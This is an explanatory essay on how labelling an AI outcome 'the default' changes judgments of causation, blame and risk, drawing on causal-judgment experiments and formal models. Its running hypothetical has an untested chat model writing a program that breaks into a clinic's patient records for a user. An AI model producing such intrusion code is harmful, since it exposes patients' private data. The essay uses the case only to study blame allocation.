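# How calling an AI outcome "the default" changes judgments of blame and risk

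## What it means to call an AI outcome the default

In debates about artificial intelligence, the default is the course of events that people treat as the starting point, so that any other course counts as a departure from it. Someone might say that, by default, companies rush to release AI models, or that very capable systems escape human control. Psychologists and legal philosophers have long observed that people looking for the cause of an event tend to pick out something abnormal rather than normal circumstances. Calling one course of AI development "the default" could therefore change who gets blamed when something goes wrong.

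In an invented example, the release case, a developer releases a chat model before its staff have finished a security test. A user asks the model for a program that will break into a clinic's patient records, the model writes one, and the user runs it and publishes the records. If the staff had finished the test, they would have found and fixed the weakness, and the model would have refused. The harm also depended on the user, since the model would not have written the program unasked.

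### Four things "by default" can mean

After the leak, a friend of the developer says that early release is the default. He may be predicting that a developer in this position will probably release early, all things considered. He would be taking into account whatever managers, customers and regulators are going to do about early release, so a count of past releases and news of a coming law are both relevant.

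Or he may mean that developers release early if nobody takes countermeasures, which are deliberate steps to prevent the bad outcome. This conditional claim is easy to confuse with a forecast, but the probabilities can be very different. Suppose (the figures are made up) that the chance of a leak is 80% if nobody acts and 10% if somebody does, and that somebody will act nine times in ten. The overall chance is then 17%, with eight points from the cases in which nobody acts and nine from the rest. "Leaks happen by default" is right if it describes what happens when nobody acts but wrong as a forecast, so two people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

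He may also have a rule in mind. Perhaps company policy lets staff finish testing after launch, so early release is the default in the sense that the company permits it or even expects it. ("Expect" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean predicting something, such as rain, or requiring it, as when a company expects its night clerk to lock the safe.) Checking this claim requires looking at the rule, since a count of releases would not settle it.

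Finally, he may be using early release as a baseline, the state or course of events against which he compares an agent's effects or a system's risk. Finishing the test would then count as extra caution, for which the developer might deserve credit. If the baseline is instead a finished test, early release is a departure that added a risk. Somebody chooses a baseline for a purpose and can choose badly, but the baseline is not true or false in the way that a forecast is.

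Published arguments about AI risk have the same ambiguity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for advanced AI, calls loss of control the "default" outcome of near-term superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The claim seems to be conditional on nothing being done to prevent that outcome, because the works cited in support include two whose titles begin "Without specific countermeasures" and "Without fundamental advances". Taken alone, though, the claim reads like a forecast. The word "default" does not settle which reading is right, and a reader who takes it as a flat prediction will be more alarmed than one who takes it as a warning about doing nothing.

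Logicians use the term more precisely. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) define a default as an assumption about what happens, or what is the case, when no further information is available. People who are told only that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Defaults are meant to be dropped in this way. Someone who assumes that a developer will release a model early should drop that assumption just as readily on learning that the developer has never shipped an untested model.

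### What usually happens and what ought to happen

The forecast draws on a statistical norm, which is what usually happens. The rule draws on a prescriptive norm, which is what ought to happen under a moral, legal or institutional rule. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021), a law-review article on how people judge causes, gives the example of students who consistently hand in their papers late. A student who is late by the usual amount breaks no statistical norm but may still have done something wrong. Similarly, if most developers ship before testing ends, the developer did the usual thing, but it may still have been impermissible.

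Halpern and Hitchcock count moral norms, laws, institutional policies and norms of proper functioning as prescriptive norms. Norms of proper functioning concern how something like a heart or a car engine ought to work, so an engine that fails falls short of a standard without any moral wrong. The release case could involve violations of all four kinds at once: a careless decision, a broken law, a launch policy that nobody followed, and a refusal mechanism that failed.

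An event is normal to the extent that it fits what usually happens, what ought to happen, or both. People go wrong when they confuse the two senses, and Halpern and Hitchcock remark on how naturally people slip from one to the other. Their example is that less than a century ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with the right hand, as if being left-handed were wrong because most people are right-handed. In the release case, someone who calls early release "the default" could slip in the same way from "everybody ships early" to "there is nothing wrong with shipping early" without noticing.

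Theorists disagree about whether a formal model should keep the two kinds of norm separate. Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible worlds in a single order of normality and let the modeller decide what goes into it. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) objects to this and represents statistical normality with ordinary probabilities, using a separate notion of norms for the rest. Keeping the two separate seems safer when checking a claim about a default, even if people blend them in their own thinking, as experiments suggest.

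### The match and the oxygen

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Courts use counterfactuals in the but-for test, where a judge asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the release case, the early release and the request are both but-for causes, because the records would have stayed private if either had not happened.

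That is because the case has a conjunctive structure, in which the outcome needs all of the factors. Halpern and Hitchcock write such structures as equations, and their method carries over easily. Let *R* be 1 if the developer releases early and 0 if it does not, let *A* be 1 if the user asks and 0 if not, and let *H* be 1 if the harm occurs. Then

*H* = min(*R*, *A*),

so that *H* takes the smaller of the two values and is 1 only when both of the others are. In a disjunctive structure any one of the factors is enough. Suppose that the user had sent the same request to a second developer's untested model, and that both models had returned a working program. Write *S* for the second release. Given the request, the equation is now *H* = max(*R*, *S*), the larger of the two values.

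The but-for test fails in the second version. If either model had not been released, the other model's program would still have done the damage, so a judge who applied the test mechanically would clear both developers. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives the example of a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start. The definition it uses, which Halpern had worked out with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, avoids this problem by asking whether the outcome depends on a factor under some suitable supposition. If we suppose that nobody dropped the match, the fire does depend on the lightning. The same reasoning applies to the match, so both count as causes. The definition also limits which suppositions are allowed, since otherwise a backup assassin who stood ready and never acted would count as having killed the victim.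 It is meant to capture actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about.

Even so, far too many things qualify as causes. A house fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, and the conjunctive equation treats them alike, yet hardly anybody says that the oxygen caused the fire. Picking one of several contributing factors as "the cause" is called causal selection, and Knobe and Shapiro stress that it comes in degrees. Someone's good mood today may depend on the sunshine, on the oxygen in the atmosphere, on having been born, and on not being covered in poisonous spiders, but people will give the sunshine most of the credit. Experimenters usually measure this by asking participants to rate how far each factor caused the outcome, and two equally necessary factors can get very different ratings.

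H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made the oxygen example famous in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, which asked what judges mean when they settle a question of causation by "common sense". According to Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, their answer was that a cause is essentially something that interferes with the normal course of events. An ordinary person would say that a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or a stroke of lightning caused a fire, not that oxygen did. But if the fire broke out in a laboratory whose staff take special care to keep oxygen out, the same person might well name the oxygen. Hart and Honoré added that what counts as normal is very often a product of habit, custom or convention.

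That remark about custom applies to AI because people decide when to release models, whereas no one decided how much oxygen the air should contain. If every developer released models before finishing its tests, observers might come to treat early release as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, and the user's request as the cause, like the match. If every other developer finished its tests, the same early release might look like the cause.

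What counts as the default also depends on who is looking. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) discusses Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India. A peasant may name the drought as the cause, while a world food authority may name the government's failure to build up reserves. Similarly, a security engineer who sees hostile requests every hour might name the release as the cause, while a detective might name the user.

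Besides abnormality, Hart and Honoré gave a special place to free and deliberate human action, which can count as the cause even when it was natural and probable. The user's request might therefore count as the cause however common such requests are. Lipton objects that normal factors are often causes. Elderly people commonly die of pneumonia, for example, and pneumonia is still what killed them. He is surely right, so abnormality cannot be a strict requirement, though it makes people more likely to pick out a factor as the cause.

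### Why unusual events stand out

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, proposed a psychological explanation. In their view, people usually judge an event against alternatives it brings to mind, some remembered and some imagined on the spot, rather than against a standard they already had. The event seems abnormal when these alternatives come to mind easily. People readily think of the routine when they see an exception to it, but think of exceptions less readily when they see the routine.

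Kahneman and Miller illustrate this with a story that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given to participants, in which a Mr Jones dies when a truck runs a red light and hits his car. In one version, he had left work at the regular time but taken an unusual route home. In the other, he had taken his regular route but left early. Participants completed the thought "If only…" as his family might have. Of the answers that mentioned the time or the route, over 80% changed the unusual feature back to the usual one.

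From this Kahneman and Miller concluded that, in an explanation, a cause cannot be a default value. It can still be common. They observed that people explained odd driving by pointing out that the driver was young, elderly, or a woman, though none of these is unusual. People seldom explained it by saying that the driver was a middle-aged man, because that was the driver they had already pictured. This requirement is weaker than Hart and Honoré's, which is that a cause be abnormal. Lipton's pneumonia probably meets the weaker one, since nobody takes pneumonia for granted. The rule also implies that an AI practice could become a default in people's minds without being the most common one.

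However, people don't always blame normal behaviour less than exceptional behaviour. Kahneman and Miller asked 138 people about two drivers who were each robbed after picking up a hitchhiker. Mr Jones almost never gave lifts, and Mr Smith often did. 88% said Jones would feel greater regret, but 77% said others would criticise Smith more severely. Kutscher and Feldman later repeated the classic experiments of this kind with 684 people, in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018), and again found more regret after exceptional behaviour. People may likewise criticise a developer more severely for shipping early if it always does so.

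Kahneman and Miller also speculated that, because accounts of a crime often present the perpetrator's actions as given, people who imagine how the harm might not have happened change the victim's actions instead. Similarly, if people come to take both early release and hostile users as given, they are left asking why the clinic had such poor security.

### Cause, blame and liability

A causal rating is a judgment of how far a factor brought about the outcome. Blame is moral criticism of an agent for that outcome. The two can differ. For example, if a contractor had forged the test report and the developer's staff believed that the test was finished, an observer could rate the release as a major cause of the leak but hardly blame the staff.

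Legal liability requires more than being a but-for cause of the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the conventional view that the law has two causal requirements. The first is "cause in fact", and the but-for test is the standard test for it. The second, usually called proximate or legal cause, excludes factors that are too remote. The doctor who delivered a future poisoner is a but-for cause of the poisoning, as Knobe and Shapiro point out, but no court would hold the doctor liable. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant breached a duty of care. Both the developer and the user pass the but-for test, so a lawsuit against the developer would probably depend on whether it had such a duty and whether the user's deliberate act breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm.

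Knobe and Shapiro think that people first judge whether an act was wrong, that this judgment affects how far they see the act as a cause, and that the causal judgment in turn affects whether they would hold anyone liable. If so, a default could affect judgments of liability by changing how wrong the act seems. Someone who has accepted early release as the norm may find it less wrong, then less of a cause, and then a weaker ground for damages, without ever having considered the damages directly.

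The choice of default can also influence other judgments. It can affect whether a developer is excused because a competitor would have released a similar model anyway. It can also affect who bears the burden of proof in a dispute about risk. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, defends a "default-failure" frame in which optimists must give concrete reasons for hope. Estimates of marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what already exists without it, depend on what the estimator assumes already exists. Engineers have to specify a default explicitly when they give an AI agent an impact penalty, a term subtracted from its reward for changing the world relative to a baseline.

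## Predicting which factor people will call the cause

To test whether people pick out abnormal events as causes, psychologists have given participants short stories, changed one detail, and checked whether participants' ratings of the causes changed. A simple formula reproduces most of the results and also applies to the release case. In some of the studies, people rated a factor as less of a cause because it was abnormal, a reversal that Hart and Honoré did not anticipate.

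### Pens, dice and a motion detector

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave participants a story about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them, despite her repeated email reminders. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

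Professors routinely took pens, so Professor Smith did nothing unusual. Smith differed from the assistant in breaking the rule, which let assistants take pens but not professors. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* (Phillips, Luguri and Knobe) used a version in which professors may take pens too, and the receptionist's emails remind everyone of this. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that participants who read that version were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem.

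Icard and colleagues also describe a study by Roxborough and Cumby that set the two kinds of norm against each other. The rule still allowed only assistants to take pens, but now the assistants never did and the professors always did. Participants on the whole still named the professor as the cause. So a developer who points out that everybody ships early may still get a high causal rating if observers think a rule forbade it. Observers may also disagree about the rule. In another study, on abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views made opposing judgments about what those who performed these acts had caused.

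The effect in the pen story is called abnormal inflation. When an outcome needs two factors, people rate one of them as more of a cause if it is abnormal than if it is normal.

A factor's rating can also depend on how normal the other factor was. In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it, and the child was injured. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) started from this case and looked for the same pattern in ordinary people's judgments.

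In one of their experiments, Suzy and Billy share an office with a motion detector that goes off if more than one person comes in at the same time. Suzy is supposed to arrive at nine. Depending on the version, Billy is either supposed to arrive at nine too or has been told to stay away. Both arrive at nine, and the detector goes off. The researchers analysed answers from 234 people, who rated their agreement that Suzy caused the detector to go off from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.11 when Billy was supposed to be there and 2.46 when he was not, although Suzy did the same thing in both cases.

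When an outcome needs two factors, people rate one as less of a cause if the other is abnormal. This effect, called supersession, can occur even when nobody misbehaves. In a second experiment, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough. Some participants read that the total had to beat 2, which is nearly certain, and others that it had to beat 11, which takes a double six. Alex won in every version. Among the 107 people whose answers the researchers kept, agreement that Alex won because of the coin flip averaged 5.19 with the easy target and 2.88 with the hard one.

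The effect disappeared when either factor alone was enough, which suggests that people don't divide a fixed amount of causation between the two. When the detector goes off if at least one person enters, Suzy's average rating was 4.62 when Billy kept to the rule and 4.53 when he broke it. When Alex needs only the coin *or* the dice, the coin's rating was 4.27 with easy dice and 4.46 with hard dice. Neither difference was statistically significant. Icard and colleagues call this pattern "no supersession with disjunction". "Little supersession" might be safer, since Morris and colleagues later varied the odds much more finely and found a weak effect in the opposite direction, mainly where the other factor was certain to occur.

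A wish to excuse the innocent party can hardly explain these judgments, because she also gets less credit for a good outcome when someone else breaks a rule. Kominsky and colleagues tested this with a story in which Billy and Suzy both log in to a company computer at nine, and in some cases Billy does so against instructions. The double login happens to delete emails that contain dangerous viruses, which participants thought was a very good outcome. Suzy's average fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy broke the rule.

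### When either factor would have been enough

Icard and colleagues asked about the person or event that changed, whereas those experiments asked about the one that stayed the same. They tested the surprising prediction that if either of two factors is enough for the outcome, people should rate a factor as *less* of a cause when it is abnormal, an effect they call abnormal deflation.

They tested it twice, recruiting 480 people each time. The first study used rules. Its four stories included the motion detector, a bridge collapse and a car that needed starting, and in each of them Billy either kept a rule or broke one. The second study used four stories about likely and unlikely events, such as the dice game. After dropping people who misremembered the story, the researchers had 426 answers in the first study and 370 in the second. The average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were these:

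| What the outcome needed | Kind of norm | Factor was normal | Factor was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | Rule | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Both factors | Likelihood | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Either factor | Rule | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Either factor | Likelihood | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by more than two points when the outcome needed both people, and lowered it by almost one point when the outcome did not. The rise varied between stories and was smallest in the one with a good outcome (getting the car to start), while the fall was about the same in every story.

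The deflation result matters for theories of why norms affect causal judgments, because people who were simply looking for someone to blame ought to rate a rule-breaker as more of a cause in both structures. It could also affect how critics argue. In the two-developer version of the release case, a critic who wants people to see the first developer as a cause of the leak might stress how reckless its release was. If participants' judgments about Billy carry over, that could lower the developer's causal rating even while it increases blame. Predicting how a norm will affect a causal rating therefore requires knowing whether the harm needed every factor or only one.

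### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues explain all four effects with one measure. It is based on the guess that when people ask whether a factor *C* caused an outcome *E*, they imagine how things might have gone, and normal events come to mind more easily, as in Kahneman and Miller's theory. P(*C*) is the chance that someone who imagines the situation will imagine *C* happening. The more normal *C* is, the higher P(*C*) will be.

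What the person checks next depends on what came to mind. Someone who imagines that *C* did not happen checks whether *C* was necessary, that is, whether *E* would have failed to happen without it. Someone who imagines that *C* did happen checks whether *C* was sufficient, that is, whether it would have brought about *E*. If a person did this many times over, the share of checks that came out positive would approach

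strength of *C* = [1 − P(*C*)] × necessity + P(*C*) × sufficiency.

To use this, we need values for the necessity and sufficiency of *C* when there is one other factor, *A*, and both occurred. To find the necessity of *C*, Icard and colleagues remove *C* and leave *A* in place. If the outcome requires both factors, it no longer occurs, so the necessity of *C* is 1. If either factor is enough, *A* still produces the outcome, so the necessity is 0.

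To measure sufficiency, they put *C* in place and let *A* vary. If either factor is enough on its own, *C* guarantees the outcome, so its sufficiency is 1. If the outcome needs both, *C* produces it only when *A* is also present, so its sufficiency is P(*A*).

Icard and colleagues take the different treatment of *A* in the two checks from earlier philosophical work, which suggests that people require a cause to be necessary only in the actual circumstances but sufficient across a range of circumstances. For example, selling gunpowder to a child leads to an injury only if the adults are careless with it. People who readily imagine careful adults will see the sale as an unreliable way of causing an injury.

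Putting the values into the formula gives, when the outcome needs both factors,

strength of *C* = [1 − P(*C*)] × 1 + P(*C*) × P(*A*) = P(*C*)P(*A*) − P(*C*) + 1,

and when either is enough,

strength of *C* = [1 − P(*C*)] × 0 + P(*C*) × 1 = P(*C*).

The conjunctive result can be written as 1 − P(*C*)[1 − P(*A*)], so *C*'s score is 1 minus the product of its own normality and *A*'s abnormality. The score rises as *C* becomes less normal (abnormal inflation) and falls as *A* becomes less normal (supersession). In the disjunctive result, the score falls as *C* becomes less normal (abnormal deflation) and does not depend on *A*, so there is no supersession.

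Icard and colleagues designed the measure to produce the three effects that were already known, so only deflation was a real test of it. Still, none of the existing measures of causal strength they reviewed, including one based on how much a cause raises the probability of its effect, produced more than two of the effects.

The dice game allows a closer check because its odds are easy to work out. The coin has a 1/2 chance, and the dice have a 35/36 chance of beating 2 (easy dice) and a 1/36 chance of beating 11 (hard dice). When Alex needs both the coin and the dice, the formula gives the coin 0.99 with easy dice and 0.51 with hard dice, and participants' ratings also fell sharply. When Alex needs only one, the formula gives 0.50 either way, and the ratings hardly moved. But with hard dice, the formula gives the coin nearly the same score in both cases, while participants rated it 2.88 when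 Alex needed both and 4.46 when Alex needed only one. The formula seems better at predicting which way a rating will move when an event becomes less normal than at comparing cases with different structures.

### The release case in numbers

The formula for outcomes that need both factors applies to the original release case. Suppose that an observer accepts early release as the default and gives it a normality of 0.9, and regards the misuse as quite abnormal, at 0.1. The release then scores

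1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19,

and the misuse scores

1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.99.

This observer will almost certainly say that the user caused the leak. Suppose somebody then persuades the observer that finishing the test is the default, so that the early release has a normality of only 0.2. The release's score jumps to 0.82 and the misuse's score falls slightly to 0.92. The leak itself hasn't changed, and the user still has the higher score, but the developer is now close to an equal cause instead of a background condition.

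The security engineer, who is used to hostile requests, might put the misuse at 0.9, which gives two more cases:

| Normality of the release | Normality of the misuse | Score of the release | Score of the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The gap between the two scores always equals the gap between the two normalities, so the less normal factor always gets the higher score. A lawyer or journalist who wants to predict which factor people will call the cause therefore needs to know only which one those people find less normal.

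Recasting the release as abnormal raises its score by 0.63 when the misuse is abnormal, but by only 0.07 when the misuse is normal, because the release is then already near the top of the scale. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested this kind of interaction with 1,008 people in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*. They confirmed two of the measure's predictions. Breaking a norm raised an agent's causal rating by more when the other agent had also broken one, and the other agent's violation lowered an agent's rating by less when that agent had broken a norm. In the table, recasting the release as abnormal lowers the misuse's score by 0.07 when the misuse is abnormal and by 0.63 when it is normal.

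The pattern reverses when there are two developers and either one's model would have been enough to produce the outcome. If we take the request as given, each release's score equals its own normality, so a release that observers regard as the default gets 0.9 and one they regard as a violation gets 0.2.

All these inputs are illustrative. No survey gives early release a normality of 0.9, and a count of past releases could not supply the figure, because normality depends on what people think ought to happen as well as what usually happens. Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine the two, so the direction of a change is a much safer prediction than its size.

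The scores predict how strongly people will agree that each factor caused the leak. They aren't percentages of responsibility, because in the second row of the table they add up to 1.74, and a court that used them to split damages 82 to 92 would be misusing them. They also don't show whether people *should* let normality affect their judgment of what caused the leak.

### Harms that have not happened yet

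Arguments about AI risk are mostly about outcomes that haven't happened yet, whereas Billy had already set off the detector. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues tested whether norms have the same effect before the outcome is known. Participants watched videos in which two balls collide and one heads for a goal, past a paddle that can block the mouth of a forked tube. Before each video, they read either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it was about to do. The video stopped before the ball arrived, and participants chose from a menu what "will cause the ball to reach the goal".

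In the first experiment, with 275 people, participants more often chose whichever event broke the rule. The rule shifted the odds by a factor of about 3 to 14, depending on the video. The result was the same in a second experiment with 359 people. In both experiments, participants chose the paddle surprisingly often when it moved, and the researchers suspected that this was because it moved last. Varying the order in a third experiment, with 365 people, confirmed that participants prefer more recent events as well as abnormal ones. In the release case, the preference for recent events would make people more likely to call the user's request the cause, since it came after the release.

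Balls cannot deserve blame, but participants might have treated them as little people. Henne and colleagues tested this in a fourth experiment. They gave the balls faces for some participants and told them that people controlled the balls, while others read that the balls obeyed the laws of physics. They also replaced the rule with five practice videos that showed what usually happened. Participants who saw the faces perceived more intention in the collision, but their preference for the abnormal event was no different.

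By analogy, people who see early release as a violation may be more likely to say it will cause a future disaster than people who see it as the default. This goes somewhat beyond the experiments, because the participants had seen every cause happen and were waiting only for the result. In a forecast about advanced AI, most of the causes are in the future too.

### What listeners infer from an explanation

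Listeners can also infer what a speaker thinks is normal from the cause the speaker names. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of a flatmate who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she is good at one and poor at the other, but not which. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would guess anatomy was her weak subject.

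To test this, the researchers first showed participants an event with one normal and one abnormal cause and asked which better explained it. Some saw billiard balls that had to get past barriers, and others saw Suzy, Billy and the motion detector. Among the 154 people in the analysis, 89% chose the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes, and 32% did when either was enough. Participants then learned which cause someone called Ben had cited for a similar event, and had to work out what he had seen. They inferred that Ben's cause was the abnormal one when the outcome needed both, and the normal one, though with less confidence, when either was enough. In a further experiment, people who knew which cause was normal could infer whether the outcome had needed both.

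Kirfel and colleagues found that people generally interpreted Ben's explanation in line with what they would have said themselves. This suggests that a default could spread without anyone stating it. If journalists write that the records leaked because a user asked for a hacking program, readers may infer that such requests are rare and that the release was routine. If they write that the records leaked because the developer skipped its tests, readers may infer that developers normally finish them. These inferences are likely to be weaker than those in the experiment, because news readers don't know, as the participants did, that exactly one of the two causes was abnormal. People writing incident reports could avoid the problem by saying how common each factor is and whether it broke a rule.

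### A rival measure, and cases that strain the formula

The main competitor to Icard and colleagues' measure comes from Tadeg Quillien, who developed it further with Christopher Lucas. In its simplest form, a factor counts as a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across the possibilities that people imagine. If the outcome needs both *C* and *A*, and these are independent, the correlation for *C* is

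√( P(*A*)[1 − P(*C*)] / [1 − P(*C*)P(*A*)] ).

With the release at 0.9 and the misuse at 0.1, the release scores 0.10 and the misuse 0.94, much as before. With the release recast at 0.2, it scores 0.29 and the misuse 0.43. On both measures, the misuse scores higher than the release in both versions, and the recasting raises the developer's score and lowers the user's. But the misuse loses more than half its score on this measure and less than a tenth on the other. Without data from real people, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how far a developer's violation would lower the user's rating.

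*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures on a harder kind of case, in which one person stops another from preventing a harm. Mike knocks a bottle in a crowded bar, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack, so the bottle falls and spills. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually say Mike was more of a cause. The researchers varied how normal it would have been for Jack to succeed by describing him as either a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, or slow and badly placed.

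Jack never touched the bottle, but his skill affected how participants rated Mike and Peter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 626 participants rated Mike well above Peter when Jack was slow (0.80 to 0.53) but only slightly above him when Jack was a juggler (0.69 to 0.60). A second experiment used five new stories and about 2,000 people. In one story, James always gets sleepy after a morning of paperwork, and a barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee. When the safeguard was routine (James has coffee every day), participants tended to rate the person who blocked it above the original cause, with averages of 0.82 and 0.67 across the stories. When the safeguard was unusual, the two average ratings were about equal. Results varied a good deal between stories, and in one, participants rated the person who blocked the safeguard much higher even when it was unusual.

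Both measures predicted this pattern, and Quillien's did slightly better. In the second experiment, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average ratings, against 0.84 for Icard and colleagues' older measure. In the first experiment, the older measure could fit the data only by treating a catch by slow Jack as almost as normal as a catch by the juggler (0.93 and 0.96), which is hard to believe. O'Neill and colleagues describe the differences as small and do not conclude that either measure is better.

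Double prevention is common in AI safety, because safeguards are meant to stop harms and people sometimes switch them off. Suppose a manager cancelled the developer's security test while it was under way. The user then corresponds to Mike, the test to Jack, and the manager to Peter. If such tests are routine and usually find the weakness, people should be more willing to name the manager as a cause. If hardly any developer runs them, people may overlook the manager's role in the harm, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that public criticism will make testing more common.

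Children do not always follow the adult pattern. In *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (2025), Ozdemir and Walker tested 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults. In one task, spinning stars of varying reliability powered a music box, which needed either two working stars or just one. As in earlier studies, 78% of adults chose the less expected star as the cause when both were needed, and 79% chose the more expected one when either was enough. Of the 32 children, 31 chose the more expected star regardless of how many were needed, and 30 of 32 did so when the task was repeated with different odds.

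The children did better in a third experiment, where they could see how the mechanism worked. Fans pushed balls into another ball to score a goal. When the outcome needed both fans, 43% of the children chose the abnormal one, compared with 6% when either fan was enough. More than half of the children first answered "both", so the forced choice may have misrepresented some of them. But the improvement suggests that the adult pattern depends partly on being able to picture how things might have gone differently. Adults who don't know how a language model works might find that just as hard, though these experiments didn't test anything so opaque.

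The formula also leaves out what an agent knew. Ozdemir and Walker describe an earlier study by Samland and colleagues, who gave five-year-olds and adults a version of the pen story in which one character breaks the rule without knowing about it. The five-year-olds still named the rule-breaker as the cause, but the adults no longer did. So in the case of the forged test report, adults might not name the developer's staff as the cause of the leak, even though the release broke the same rule as before. One could try to account for this by assigning an innocent violation a higher normality, but the formula doesn't specify how much higher.

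## Deciding whether normality should influence causal judgments

In the release case, an observer who stops treating early release as the default will probably rate the developer as more of a cause of the leak, even though the leak itself is the same. Whether to correct for this depends partly on why the rating changed. If it changed only because the observer wanted to punish the developer, the change is a mistake. If the observer was using "cause" to mean roughly "responsible", the change may be reasonable, but it would be a mistake to read the rating as a finding about how the leak happened.

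### Four explanations of the effect

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, propose that norms affect which counterfactuals seem relevant, and that causal intuitions depend on those counterfactuals. Icard and colleagues' formula develops this idea. The best support for the idea comes from cases involving objects that nobody would want to blame. In one of Hitchcock and Knobe's stories, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but both do. People were more inclined to name the red wire as the cause.

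A critic could reply that English speakers also call a faulty wire "responsible" for a short circuit, so the wire example does not rule out a judgment about responsibility. The coin and dice examples are harder to explain this way, because an unlikely throw breaks no rule. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, the observer of the leak has noticed a real dependence but may have neglected others. The observer can correct this by considering other alternatives too, such as what would have happened if the user had never asked.

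The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks people often want to blame someone first, and then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. In his 1992 experiment, participants read about a speeding driver who hits another car. They rated him as more of a cause if he was rushing home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hiding an anniversary present for them. The philosopher Justin Sytsma replied that participants may have assumed the man hiding cocaine was a worse driver. When Sytsma held driving ability fixed, the effect disappeared. If Alicke is right about the release case, though, the observer should discard the change in the rating.

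Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose think there is often no error to correct, because in ordinary use "X caused Y" already means something like "X is responsible for Y". *Reversing the Norm Effect on Causal Attributions* (Schwenkler and Sytsma, 2020) supports this view. When the outcome was good, participants gave the larger causal role to the person who had followed the rule. This fits how people give credit, but abnormality doesn't explain it, because breaking a rule is equally abnormal whether the outcome is good or bad.

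But the evidence on good outcomes is mixed. In the study by Kominsky and colleagues, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause of the lucky deletion of the viruses when Billy broke a rule, and his disobedience is an odd reason to take credit from her. If "cause" does include responsibility, the observer need not revise the rating, but citing it as an additional reason to hold the developer responsible would count the broken rule twice.

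Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) think the problem lies in the question. In their view, "cause" can be purely descriptive or can concern accountability, and participants often answer in the second sense. This would explain why the adults stopped naming a rule-breaker as the cause once they learned that he did not know the rule, since ignorance usually makes people less accountable. But Güver and Kneer (2025) point out another explanation in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*. Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips argue that an innocent violation does not strike people as abnormal, so they are not drawn to imagine the alternative. If Samland and Waldmann are right, the remedy is to ask a clearer question. For example, "Would the records have stayed private if the staff had finished the test?" leaves less room for accountability than "Who caused the leak?"

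### Breaking a pointless rule

One way to test these explanations is to use a rule that has nothing to do with the harm. Obeying such a rule would not have prevented the harm, and breaking it should not make anyone more responsible for it.

Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, adapted a Swiss court case. Mark is rollerblading along a path behind a pedestrian, Lauren. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps aside, and Mark runs into her. Some participants read a version that mentioned no rules. In the other versions, Mark broke a rule that banned rollerbladers from the path, required them to wear helmets, or required them to wear grey T-shirts.

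All three rules made participants more inclined to say that Mark caused the accident. Among the 220 people in the analysis, the ban raised his causal rating by 1.50 standard deviations, the helmet rule by 0.65 and the T-shirt rule by 0.78. In a second experiment, 284 people judged how foreseeable an accident was before they read about the collision. The T-shirt rule barely changed that judgment but still raised Mark's causal rating afterwards by 0.58.

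This counts against Sytsma's view that a violation should matter only if it bears on the outcome. It seems to count less against Hitchcock and Knobe's view, because participants read that Mark was not allowed on the path without a grey shirt. They may have imagined him obeying the rule by staying off the path, which would have prevented the collision.

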